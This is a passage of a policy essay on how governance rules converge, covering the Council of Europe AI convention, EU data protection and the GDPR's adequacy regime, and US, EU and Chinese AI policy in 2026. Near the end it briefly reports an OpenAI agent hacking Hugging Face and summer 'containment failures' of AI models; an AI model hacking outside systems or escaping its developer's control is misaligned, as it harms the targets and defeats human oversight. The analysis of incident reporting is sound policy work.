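The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain, Israel and the European Union signed on the first day, and Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine signed in 2025. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. A year after it opened, no signatory had ratified it.

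The convention requires governments to make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must adopt measures to identify and reduce risks, which may include testing before first use, and consider whether to ban some uses. The convention covers public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each government chooses between applying the convention's duties and taking "other appropriate measures". The convention does not cover national defence. A conference of the parties will discuss how governments carry it out, but no court or inspectorate will enforce it.

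On Abbott and Snidal's scales, this treaty is [O,–,–], like the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. It does not require developers to publish a framework, set thresholds or report incidents, and has no clause on whistleblowers. A government could ratify it without changing how it treats frontier models.

The convention does make a nonbinding norm binding. Its definition of an AI system is nearly identical to the one in the OECD's AI Principles, and the AI Act's definition is also close. Governments had little to lose by sharing a definition, and companies gained from not having to work with several. The duties were harder to agree on. The European Commission negotiated with the AI Act in mind and planned to implement the convention through the Act, so joining would change little in EU law. Downs and colleagues would call such a treaty shallow, although it could matter more in countries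 that have no AI law.

### Delays and repeals

Binding obligations can also be removed. Biden's 2023 order required developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the federal government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025, ending the federal duty after less than fifteen months. California's law took effect almost a year later, and it could be vulnerable too. It does not apply where federal law overrides it, and the Trump administration wants a single federal law in place of different state ones.

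The EU has postponed a large part of the AI Act. Its rules on "high-risk" systems were due to apply in August 2026. A later law, the AI Omnibus, moved them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as machinery (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). In 2025 the Commission also withdrew a proposal to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue.

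Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that the duties on general-purpose models kept their timetable. This may be partly because they already had a Code. The high-risk rules rely on detailed technical standards, which Europe's standards bodies had not finished. When the Commission proposed delaying those rules in November 2025, it wanted to tie the new dates to the standards being ready. A legislature that leaves the details to a voluntary standard may have to wait for the people writing it. But companies had also lobbied for a delay, and the Commission wanted to cut regulation to make Europe more competitive, so the unfinished standards are probably not the whole explanation.

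National governments were late as well. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single contact point for the Act. The Omnibus postponed some duties but also added a ban to the Act. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content about people who have not consented.

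## Who drove convergence in data protection

Data protection law regulates how governments and companies handle information about identifiable people. In September 1980, two international organisations approved texts with similar principles six days apart, but only one was binding. In 1995 the European Union passed a stricter law that limited the export of Europeans' data to countries without adequate protection. Most countries now have a data privacy law. Scholars disagree about whether this is mainly because of the European market, the regulators or the principles themselves.

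### A recommendation and a treaty

The Council of Europe's ministers adopted the binding *Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (Convention 108) on 17 September 1980 and opened it for signature in January 1981. The OECD adopted its nonbinding *Recommendation of the Council concerning Guidelines Governing the Protection of Privacy* on 23 September 1980. Under the OECD's eight principles, organisations should collect data lawfully, use them only for stated purposes, keep them accurate and secure, and let people see and correct their own records. Convention 108 contains much the same list, with extra safeguards for sensitive data such as health records and political opinions.

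The two groups of drafters stayed in close contact. Australia, Canada, Japan and the United States sent observers to the talks on the convention, according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (1981). Both groups also drew on earlier national work. The German state of Hesse passed the first data protection law in 1970, and Sweden passed the first national one in 1973. Also in 1973, an American government committee published a set of "fair information practices". The OECD guidelines contain a revised version of this set, according to The IT Law Wiki.

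A state that joins the convention must write the principles into its own law before the convention takes effect there, and must provide sanctions for violations. The OECD guidelines are not binding, so a member that ignores them breaks no legal obligation. On Abbott and Snidal's scales, the convention rates roughly high on obligation [O,p,–] and the guidelines low [–,p,–], while both rate moderate on precision and low on delegation.

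The OECD's governments also wanted data to keep flowing between countries because they feared that the new national laws would obstruct trade, as *The OECD Privacy Framework* (OECD, 2013) recounts. Under the guidelines, members should therefore not restrict data flows to other members that substantially observe the principles. Michael Kirby, the Australian judge who chaired the expert group, later called it "something of a miracle" that the guidelines emerged.

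The convention followed the staged theory more closely than the ozone treaties did. In 1972, experts at the Council of Europe planned for nonbinding resolutions, then national laws, then a treaty. The ministers adopted the resolutions in 1973 and 1974, and the explanatory report lists seven member states with general data protection laws by the end of the decade. Sweden is on the list, but its law came before the 1974 resolution, so the list overstates what the resolutions achieved.

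States were then slow to ratify the treaty. By November 1982, thirteen had signed it but only Sweden had ratified it. It entered into force in October 1985 with the minimum of five ratifications. Spain, one of the five, had no general data protection law until 1992, although the treaty required one from the start.

The European Commission had seen this risk. Its *Recomendação da Comissão de 29 de Julho de 1981* (1981) welcomed the convention as a way to give Europe a uniform level of protection, asked member states to ratify it by the end of 1982, and reserved the Commission's right to propose a Community law if they did not. By September 1990 only seven of the twelve member states had ratified it. The Commission then proposed a directive, an EU law that member states must write into their own statutes. In its *Recommendation for a Council Decision on the Opening of Negotiations* (1990),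 it also proposed that the Community itself join the convention.

### Regulators with the power to block data

The size of the European market does not explain why the Commission acted when it did, eight years after its own deadline. In *Protectors of Privacy*, first published in 2008, the political scientist Abraham Newman attributes the directive largely to the national data protection authorities that France, Germany and others had set up in the 1970s (Newman 2018).

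These authorities could stop a company from sending personal data abroad. In 1989 the French authority refused to let Fiat's French subsidiary send employee records to Italy, which had no data protection law, until the Italian parent company signed a contract promising to protect them. A few decisions like this threatened the single market that the Community was trying to complete by the end of 1992. The authorities also lobbied together for European legislation. Many companies had opposed such a law, but they began to prefer a common rule to a series of national vetoes.

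In *Protectors of Privacy*, a review of Newman's book, Parsons emphasises that the authorities mattered because they had coercive powers. The directive therefore only partly supports the view that networks of regulators make rules converge. These officials did cooperate across borders, but national statutes had already given them powers they could threaten to use. Newman's account also depends on the single market, because blocking Fiat's data would have troubled the Commission much less if it had not been trying to remove barriers between member states.

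The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive gave national data protection authorities a formal network, the Article 29 Working Party, which could only advise. Each country wrote and enforced its own version of the rules, and the versions differed. The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016, and since May 2018 it has applied directly in every member state. The GDPR replaced the working party with the European Data Protection Board, made up of the heads of the same authorities and the EU's own data protection supervisor.

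The Board can issue binding decisions when national authorities disagree. The lead authority, in the country where a company has its main European base, investigates and sends a draft decision to the others, which have four weeks to object. If the lead authority rejects an objection, the Board decides, normally by a two-thirds majority, and the lead authority must follow the Board's ruling within a month.

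The best-known example concerned Facebook's transfers of European users' data to the United States. The Irish authority proposed ordering Facebook's owner, Meta, to suspend the transfers, but did not propose a fine. Authorities in other countries objected, and in April 2023 the Board instructed Ireland to impose one, which an advisory working party could not have done. Ireland then fined Meta €1.2 billion, which was still the largest privacy fine anywhere in July 2026, according to *International U.S. Data Privacy Laws and Regulations You Need to Know*.

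### The test of adequate protection

The OECD guidelines and Convention 108 allowed governments to restrict data exports to countries with weak protection, and the directive required EU members to do so. Companies could send personal data outside the EU only if the destination ensured "an adequate level of protection" or if an exception applied, such as the person's consent or an approved contract. The GDPR kept this test. Schwartz (2013) argues in *EU US Privacy Collision* that the power to block transfers strengthened Europe's influence on privacy rules elsewhere.

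The European Commission decides whether a country's data protection is adequate. It examines the country's privacy law and respect for the rule of law, whether an independent authority enforces the law, whether individuals can go to court, and what the police and intelligence services may do with the data. It also considers whether the country has joined Convention 108. The European Data Protection Board gives a nonbinding opinion, a committee of member states votes, and the Commission must review its decision at least every four years. The EU's Court of Justice can annul the decision. In 2015 the court ruled that "adequate" protection must be essentially equivalent to protection in the EU but need not be identical.

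Suppose a German insurer must choose a company in Uruguay or Paraguay to process its claims. Uruguay has an adequacy decision, so the insurer can send files there as it would to France. For Paraguay, it would have to sign standard contract terms, check whether the authorities there could read the files, and perhaps encrypt them. The Paraguayan company may lose the business even if it handles data well, so it has a reason to ask its government for a European-style law, much as exporters did in Vogel's account of the California effect.

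Several governments changed their laws before they received a decision.

| Country | Change in national law | Adequacy decision |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | General law for private companies, in force from 2001 | 2001, for commercial organisations |
| Argentina | General law in 2000 | 2003 |
| Uruguay | General law in 2008 | 2012 |
| New Zealand | Limits in 2010 on passing on foreign data | 2012 |
| Japan | Independent regulator, through a reform passed in 2015 | 2019, with extra rules for European data |
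| South Korea | Stronger, independent regulator in 2020 | 2021 |
| Australia | Extension to companies in 2001, exempting most small businesses | None |

Australia shows the limits of this incentive. The working party criticised its exemption for small businesses in 2001, but Australia kept the exemption and went without an adequacy decision for at least two decades. Its companies used contracts to receive data from Europe instead. Japan found an easier way to obtain a decision. Its regulator wrote supplementary rules that protect data from Europe more strictly than other data, so Japanese citizens have gained less from the decision than Europeans whose data go to Japan.

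Companies can also separate users by country. When the GDPR took effect, Microsoft extended its main rights to customers worldwide. Facebook, however, moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from terms with its Irish company to terms with its American one, out of the law's reach. Large companies can evidently afford to keep different privacy rules for different users, so Bradford's condition of non-divisibility holds only in part. People outside Europe have depended more on their own governments copying the law than on companies applying it everywhere.

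The reward, the European Commission's recognition that a country's data protection is adequate, is also rare. By the end of 2025 only about fifteen countries and territories had received it, some as small as Andorra and the Faroe Islands. *Reality and Illusion in EU Data Transfer Regulation Post Schrems* (Kuner, 2017) also suggests that some of the protection the transfer rules promise is illusory in practice.

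### How the number of laws grew

Graham Greenleaf, an Australian law professor, has counted national data privacy laws since 2011. The figures by decade come from Greenleaf and Cottier's *2020 ends a decade of 62 new data privacy laws*, and the last row follows from the total in Greenleaf's *172 Countries with Data Privacy Laws* (2025).

| Period | Countries with a first law | Running total |
|---|---|---|
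| 1970s | 10 | 10 |
| 1980s | 10 | 20 |
| 1990s | 20 | 40 |
| 2000s | 40 | 80 |
| 2010s | 62 | 142 |
| 2020 to March 2025 | 30 | 172 |

Since 2020, an average of 5.4 countries a year have adopted their first data protection law, compared with 6.2 in the 2010s and 3.3 since 1973. By early 2023, only 18 percent of UN members had neither a law nor a bill, according to MLex's *Once a global rarity, data protection laws 'becoming ubiquitous,' new research shows* (2023). A more recent count by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, used a different method and found data protection frameworks in 179 of 240 jurisdictions (*Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory*).

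About three-quarters of the countries in Greenleaf's table passed their first law in 2000 or later, after the directive's export rule had taken effect. This fits the market explanation, but the internet spread over the same years, and governments would have had reasons to regulate personal data without EU pressure. Some of the new laws also came from countries that wanted to join the EU, which requires new members to adopt its rules. Albania, a candidate, passed a law in December 2024 whose text says it is aligned with the GDPR, according to CEPA, a think tank.

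The count, which treats separate legal jurisdictions as countries, also partly builds in the convergence it appears to measure. *Sheherezade and the 101 Data Privacy Laws* (Greenleaf, 2013) defined a data privacy law largely by the requirements of the OECD guidelines and Convention 108, so a country that regulated personal data on quite different principles would not appear in the total. The content of the laws is better evidence of European influence. Twelve countries passed their first data privacy law in the year or so to March 2022, and *Now 157 Countries* (Greenleaf, 2022) found that the GDPR had substantially influenced most of these laws.

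### Principles that spread without a threat

The principles had converged before anyone could use market access to spread them. By 1980, more than a third of the OECD's 24 members had national laws, and most of those laws contained similar rules. Australia's Privacy Act of 1988, passed seven years before the EU directive, took its eleven principles directly from the OECD guidelines. New Zealand followed in 1993 with an act that had twelve principles and covered companies as well as the government. The Commission had already published its draft directive by then, but the export rule did not apply until 1998.

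Canada's route shows how a nonbinding norm can become binding in two steps. A committee of companies, officials, trade unions and consumer groups used the OECD guidelines as its starting point for a voluntary code, which the Canadian Standards Association published in 1996. Parliament then put the code's ten principles into the new privacy law and required companies to follow them. Much of the urgency came from the EU. The directive was already in place, and Canada's government had Europe in mind when it proposed the law.

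New Zealand's 2010 amendment to its privacy law shows how hard the motives are to separate. The OECD cites it as proof of its guidelines' lasting influence, because the amendment refers to them by name. But New Zealand passed it largely to satisfy the European Commission, which wanted assurance that European data would not pass through New Zealand to countries with no data protection. The Commission issued its adequacy decision two years later.

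Ideas explain the provisions the laws share better than they explain who the laws cover and who enforces them. Australia's 1988 act applied only to federal government bodies, and was extended to companies thirteen years later, after the directive. In 2011 the OECD reported that groups of officials inside government departments oversaw privacy in Japan and South Korea. Both countries have since created independent regulators and obtained adequacy decisions. Their governments also had domestic reasons for reform, including public anger over large data leaks, but the Commission looks for an independent regulator, and the OECD's original eight principles don't include one.

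### Pacific countries and the United States

Governments around the Pacific tried a voluntary alternative through the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), which in 2004 endorsed a nonbinding privacy framework based on the OECD guidelines. In 2011 APEC added a system of cross-border privacy rules, which countries can choose to join. A company asks an approved private body to certify that its practices meet the rules, and a national regulator can then act against the company if it breaks its promise to follow them.

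Nine of APEC's 21 members had joined its privacy certification scheme by the early 2020s, but only a few dozen companies, most of them American, had obtained a certificate. By contrast, Progressive Policy Institute (2020), an American think tank, reported that more than 5,300 companies had joined Privacy Shield, an arrangement between the United States and the EU. Both schemes were voluntary and relied on the US Federal Trade Commission to punish companies that broke their commitments. Privacy Shield gave its members the right to receive European data. An APEC certificate had little value in countries that did not restrict data exports, since companies could already send data out of those countries without one.

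In 2022 the participants set up a separate forum so that countries outside the region could join. Some Pacific governments have also accepted binding duties contrary to Europe's. The trans-Pacific trade agreement that took effect in December 2018 limits its parties' freedom to restrict data exports. Greenleaf (2019) noted in *Global Data Privacy Laws 2019* that at least three of them may already have made contrary commitments.

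The United States is the strongest evidence that neither ideas nor market access is enough to bring about convergence. Its officials developed many of the principles and helped write the OECD guidelines. The Commerce Department then wrote to 750 corporations urging them to adopt the guidelines voluntarily. Congress has passed privacy laws for federal agencies, credit reports, health care and finance, but as of July 2026 the country had no general federal privacy law. The nearest attempt, in 2022, cleared a House committee by 53 votes to 2 but never reached a full House vote, partly because Californians objected that it would displace their state's law.

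States have filled some of the gap, and 24 had passed comprehensive consumer privacy laws by July 2026. They often copy each other, and Alabama's law of April 2026 largely follows Virginia's model, according to Privacy Analytics' *Data Privacy Frontline Report* (2026). Virginia's model lets companies use most data until a customer objects, while the GDPR requires a legal basis from the start. Market access has therefore produced American laws that resemble one another more than they resemble Europe's.

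The American government was powerful enough to negotiate a special arrangement, so American companies could keep receiving European data without a federal data protection law. The European Commission accepted a voluntary scheme called Safe Harbour in 2000. The Court of Justice annulled it in 2015, after the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems complained about American surveillance, and annulled its successor, Privacy Shield, in July 2020. A third arrangement followed in 2023. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, judges that these deals have been legally unstable but have mostly kept data moving.

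European regulators criticised the drafts of the last two arrangements, but the Commission approved both. The Board can force Ireland to fine Meta, but its opinions on adequacy are only advisory, so it cannot stop the Commission from making a deal with Washington. The court's rulings did change American law on surveillance. In 2022 President Biden ordered limits on surveillance and created a new body to hear complaints from Europeans, but Congress did not change the rules on what companies may do with Americans' data.

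### What became of the nonbinding texts

After the EU adopted its directive, the older international texts became more like it. In 2001 the Council of Europe added a protocol to Convention 108 that requires independent authorities and adequate protection for data sent to countries outside the treaty. In 2013 the OECD revised its guidelines to say that members should establish enforcement authorities and that companies should report serious data breaches to those authorities, and to the people affected if the breach is likely to harm them. A 2002 California law had already required companies to tell affected residents about breaches, so the EU was not the only source of new ideas.

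One purpose of the guidelines was to prevent restrictions on data exports, but the EU imposed them anyway. The guidelines lasted because governments used them as a template, and because they offered common terms to countries that wanted to trade data without accepting all of Europe's law. Ratification of the binding treaty has been slow. The modernised Convention 108 opened for signature in October 2018 and needs 38 ratifications to enter into force. It reached 34 in May 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026). The GDPR took effect two years after its adoption and did not need the consent of governments outside the EU.

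Most of the content of data protection rules came from soft law. After a large market made that content binding and attached a penalty for outsiders, other countries adopted stricter rules on oversight and data exports, which 15 years of guidelines had not produced. Voluntary schemes attracted many companies only when joining gave them access to that market. This pattern applies to countries that could not bargain for an exception, as the United States could.

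In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the EU's own rules. According to TerraLex's *Global Trends in Privacy and Data Protection 2026* (2026), the proposal, part of the Digital Omnibus, would narrow the definition of personal data and relax the duty to report breaches. Greenleaf (2025) had already concluded in *Global data privacy laws 2025* that revisions to existing laws now matter more than first laws in new countries. A government that copied the GDPR mainly for access to Europe could relax its own law to match without putting its data flows at risk, but one that copied it because it agreed with the principles would have much less reason to do so.

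## Who is driving convergence in AI

In data protection, the European Union had both a strict law and the power to cut off data to countries without one. No government has that combination in AI. The EU has the most detailed law on frontier models but hosts few of the companies that build them. The US government can keep most of the leading developers from releasing a model, but it has no general law on how to make one safe. China regulates its own developers, mostly on content, and wants a new international body. Some American developers have begun to propose legislation.

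### Signing and refusing the European Code

On 1 August 2025, the European Commission published its first list of signatories to the Code of Practice, with about 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft (Kroet, 2025). Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

That accusation goes too far, because Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act's transparency and copyright rules. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, three of the main Chinese developers, are not on the European Commission's list of signatories.

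| Developer | EU Code, safety chapter (2025) | White House accord (September 2026) | Paris Call (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google, xAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft, Mistral AI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| Meta, Nvidia | No | Yes | No |
| Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek | No | No | No |

Google, Amazon and xAI signed the Code but not the Paris Call. Both texts are voluntary, but only the Code makes it easier to comply with a law that applies anyway. Privacy Shield attracted far more companies than the APEC privacy certificate for much the same reason. Pressure from Washington doesn't explain the difference well, because the administration had openly criticised the Code but only declined to sign the Call.

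It is harder to tell whether signatories follow the Code outside Europe. The Code doesn't require them to, but a company that assesses a model's risks for the European market already has the results when it sells the same model in India. The leading American developers had safety frameworks before the Code existed, and California now requires such frameworks too, so a framework that covers American users is weak evidence of a Brussels effect.

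A better test of the EU's influence would use a duty that only the EU imposes, such as the Code's rule on access for independent evaluators. It would be good evidence if companies cited the Code when giving the same access to evaluators who don't work for any European authority. Anthropic has gone further than the Code in one respect by giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, presents this as the company's own initiative.

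The EU's newer labelling rules may affect users outside Europe more easily. Since 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), chatbots must tell users that they are talking to a machine, and AI-made images, video and audio must carry machine-readable marks. More than 180 organisations have signed a separate voluntary code on labelling. 高 reports that OpenAI is one of them, and that it marks its output with content credentials (a record of a file's origin) and an invisible watermark called SynthID. A company can show the chatbot notice only to Europeans, but a watermark stays in an image wherever people send it.

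### Licensing without a licensing law

The US government became involved because of AI models' hacking abilities. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which the government asks developers for access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that national security agencies must build a classified test of hacking ability, then design a framework through which developers may ask whether an unreleased model is covered.

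The order says that it creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". An analysis on Just Security, a law and policy site, points out that the president could not create one without statutory authority, and predicts that courts would quickly stop any attempt.

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used existing export control powers on Mythos and on Fable, its publicly available version. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable. Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone until 1 July. The ban on foreigners probably cut off Americans too because a company can easily look up its users' locations but not their nationalities.

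On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, according to the risk consultancy RANE (2026). Twelve days later the administration cleared a general release.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that none of these steps amounts to licensing on its own but that together they do. Its author, Adam Conner, made the same argument in October on Lawfare, a national security law site. Lee (2026) had reached that conclusion by the end of June in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*.

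Two interventions in one month are a small sample, and in OpenAI's case the government only made a request. But OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose its two best models. A company that agrees to a request also has no order to challenge in court, so the legal limit that the Just Security analysis relies on may never apply. If developers are afraid to break an unwritten rule, it can bind them as tightly as a written one, at least while they expect the government to act again.

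The framework still differs from an ordinary licence, because an applicant for a licence can read the conditions and appeal against a refusal. In July the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) noted that the government had not released the procedures, standards or definitions. Three months later, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the approach a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in particular companies without clear rules. Conner worries about favouritism, because the government could approve one political party as a "trusted partner" with early access to a new model and turn down its opponents without anyone outside knowing.

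The June controls had a larger immediate effect on users abroad than any other measure of the year, since one agency in Washington made a model unavailable worldwide for almost three weeks. But they did not bring countries' rules closer together. Other governments cannot copy the framework because they cannot read it. Those whose citizens lost access have more reason to support their own developers, or to buy from China, than to imitate American policy. RANE similarly warns that restrictions on American models could help Chinese competitors sell theirs abroad.

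Conner also leaves open whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, a British or Japanese safety institute would have to wait for American permission before testing a new American model. The international network of institutes depends on members being able to run the same tests, so such a restriction could harm the network more than the change of name did.

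### Washington and Beijing

President Trump and President Xi Jinping of China met three times in 2026 before December. After their September meeting in Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. The one-page Chinese statement was light on details, according to an Associated Press report in ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence".

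Such a channel is the easiest agreement for two rivals to make. Each government gains from being able to ask the other whether an attack on its power grid was ordered or caused by a runaway program, and neither has to limit its own developers. Setting one up closely resembles the traffic-light problems for which Guzman and Meyer think nonbinding agreements are enough. The two sides would still have to agree on what counts as an incident, which is difficult because each may prefer not to report its own.

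Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC they had agreed it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". The same day, Trump said he opposed strong regulation meant to control the technology and would not allow it. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to stay under human control. Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips.

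The most specific result was on military AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This is much wider than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Joe Biden, which was on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement's scope is unclear, though. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent refers at one point to "any military decisions" and at another only to major operations. A drone that picks its own target in a skirmish would violate the first version but perhaps not the second.

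*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes the consultant George Chen, who thinks the United States and China may start with something easy, such as farm trade, to build trust for harder subjects. This is a small example of the voluntary-first argument. Downs and colleagues would reply that the easy subjects are easy because neither side gives anything up. Neither side has given anything up in the AI talks so far, either.

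### China's proposals for a world body

China has offered more designs for international AI institutions than the United States has. Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. At a Shanghai conference in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to host in the city. The accompanying action plan gives the United Nations the central role and stresses shared infrastructure, open-source models and help for developing countries. In its own AI Action Plan, released three days before the proposal, the Trump administration told American officials to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies.

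These proposals mostly promise access to AI and a vote on its governance, which many poorer countries want more than limits on frontier models. They contain little on what a developer must do before releasing such a model. An organisation like this could make its members' technical standards and vocabulary more alike without making any of them stricter about dangerous models. It would also have no power over American developers unless the United States joined, and in Drezner's scheme this is how rival standards begin.

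### Developers who ask for law

On 10 June 2026, two days before the government blocked its models, Anthropic called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei argued Trump's executive order should go further and require tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that in September Amodei called for companies to slow the pace of frontier development, and that other major developers supported the call.

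In October *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Under the draft, as described in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

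*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July. Both would require outside evaluators and displace state laws on frontier AI. But under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. The draft would also require a judge to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer and users, but it does not mention the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim considers the draft's provisions on company security and on models that escape containment better than the FRONTIER Act's.

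Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the wording on state laws in the company's draft bill was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Cimino's explanation that the draft put the company's earlier proposals into legal language and left out some of what it would eventually want. Mowshowitz was unpersuaded because he thinks a first draft tends to anchor later bargaining.

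Six weeks later, Amodei (2026) published a different outline in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which bases legislation on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, "speed limits" on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Parekh (2026) summarises the details in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*.

| Question | Leaked draft, October | Essay, November |
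|---|---|---|
| Who could stop a model? | A federal court, if Commerce asked | A government agency, through a defined process |
| What could it stop? | Release or use | Release, and training inside the company |
| On what grounds? | An imminent catastrophe of three kinds | Capabilities that exceed the company's safeguards |
| Who would test models? | Evaluators who register and certify themselves | Agencies, or third parties they license |
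| What happens to state laws? | Federal law displaces those on frontier AI | States may mostly go further |

The speed limit would make a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version for itself. Amodei also intends the principles to be used in state and foreign laws. A developer that promotes the same template to many legislatures could make their rules more similar without any treaty or network of officials. That has not happened outside the United States yet.

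OpenAI's leaders published their own essay the same day. They called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and disclosed that the company had paused training its most capable models in September. But Parekh notes that they describe no role for government and no means of enforcement. OpenAI's legislative plan from earlier in the year did propose strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American testing institute. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises that plan for listing obligations that depend on steps the plan leaves out.

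### Why a company might want to be bound

Amodei thinks Anthropic can pull competitors towards safer practices by example, partly because recruits tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He concedes that competition also pushes companies away from safer practices, so he would still need a law to reach those that don't care about recruits' opinions.

The events of June added a more immediate reason. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some people in the industry had begun to miss the kind of regulation Biden favoured. Companies can plan around a published rule, even a strict one, more easily than around a sudden order. In his essay, Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary and secretive decisions. Hashim interprets the October draft as a company's attempt to protect itself from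 an unpredictable executive branch.

Critics see a third motive. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to the president, called the November plan "regulatory capture". The economist George Stigler argued in his classic 1971 account of capture that industries often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors. Embedded evaluators and audits cost roughly the same whatever a company's size, so they burden small developers more, and developers that publish their weights may be unable to meet some of the requirements at all.

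The charge fits the October draft better than the November essay. The draft would have replaced several state laws with one that let companies choose among competing auditors and made it difficult to stop a model. The main power proposed in the essay would apply first to the most capable models, including Anthropic's, and slowing the leaders normally helps the companies behind them. A small developer could still suffer if the government set its thresholds low and kept them there, so the details would matter more than anyone's motives.

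Antitrust law gives developers another reason to prefer a statute. Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, but Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, had said that safety work need not wait for one.

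The subscribers have to show that the companies agreed, and the Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough by itself. If they can show an agreement, good intentions may not make it legal. In 1978 the same court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because it kept buildings safe. By contrast, companies that jointly ask Congress for a law are largely immune from antitrust claims for doing so, and nobody can sue them for obeying it.

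Competitors can therefore agree in a voluntary pact to hire auditors or share test methods with little legal risk, but they would face much more if they jointly limited how fast they develop models. This may be one reason the White House accord contains no such limit. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about this risk in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

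### Incidents as triggers

The Antarctic ozone hole, the Bhopal disaster and the attacks of 11 September 2001 all sped up rules that governments or industries had been slow to accept. AI had two comparable events in 2026: the announcement of Mythos, a warning from its own developer that led to the June order within weeks, and the July hack of Hugging Face by an OpenAI agent. By the end of September, developers had backed a slowdown, 20 leaders had signed the Call for Control, the United States and China had agreed on their incident channel, and the White House had its accord.

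The timing doesn't prove the hack caused all of this. The FRONTIER Act was based on a June draft, and the EU had set the start date for its enforcement powers two years earlier, although the hack did shape the AI Office's first questions. Everything new in September was voluntary. Congress took nearly two years to legislate after Bhopal, so it is too early to say the 2026 incidents have failed to produce a statute.

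An incident can lead to new rules only if people hear about it. No law clearly required OpenAI to tell the public about the Hugging Face hack. After that summer's containment failures, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said voluntary reports had proved insufficient and called for mandatory reporting with powers to investigate. Without such a duty, the companies that would be subject to new rules largely decide which incidents become public.

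### How the four views' predictions have fared

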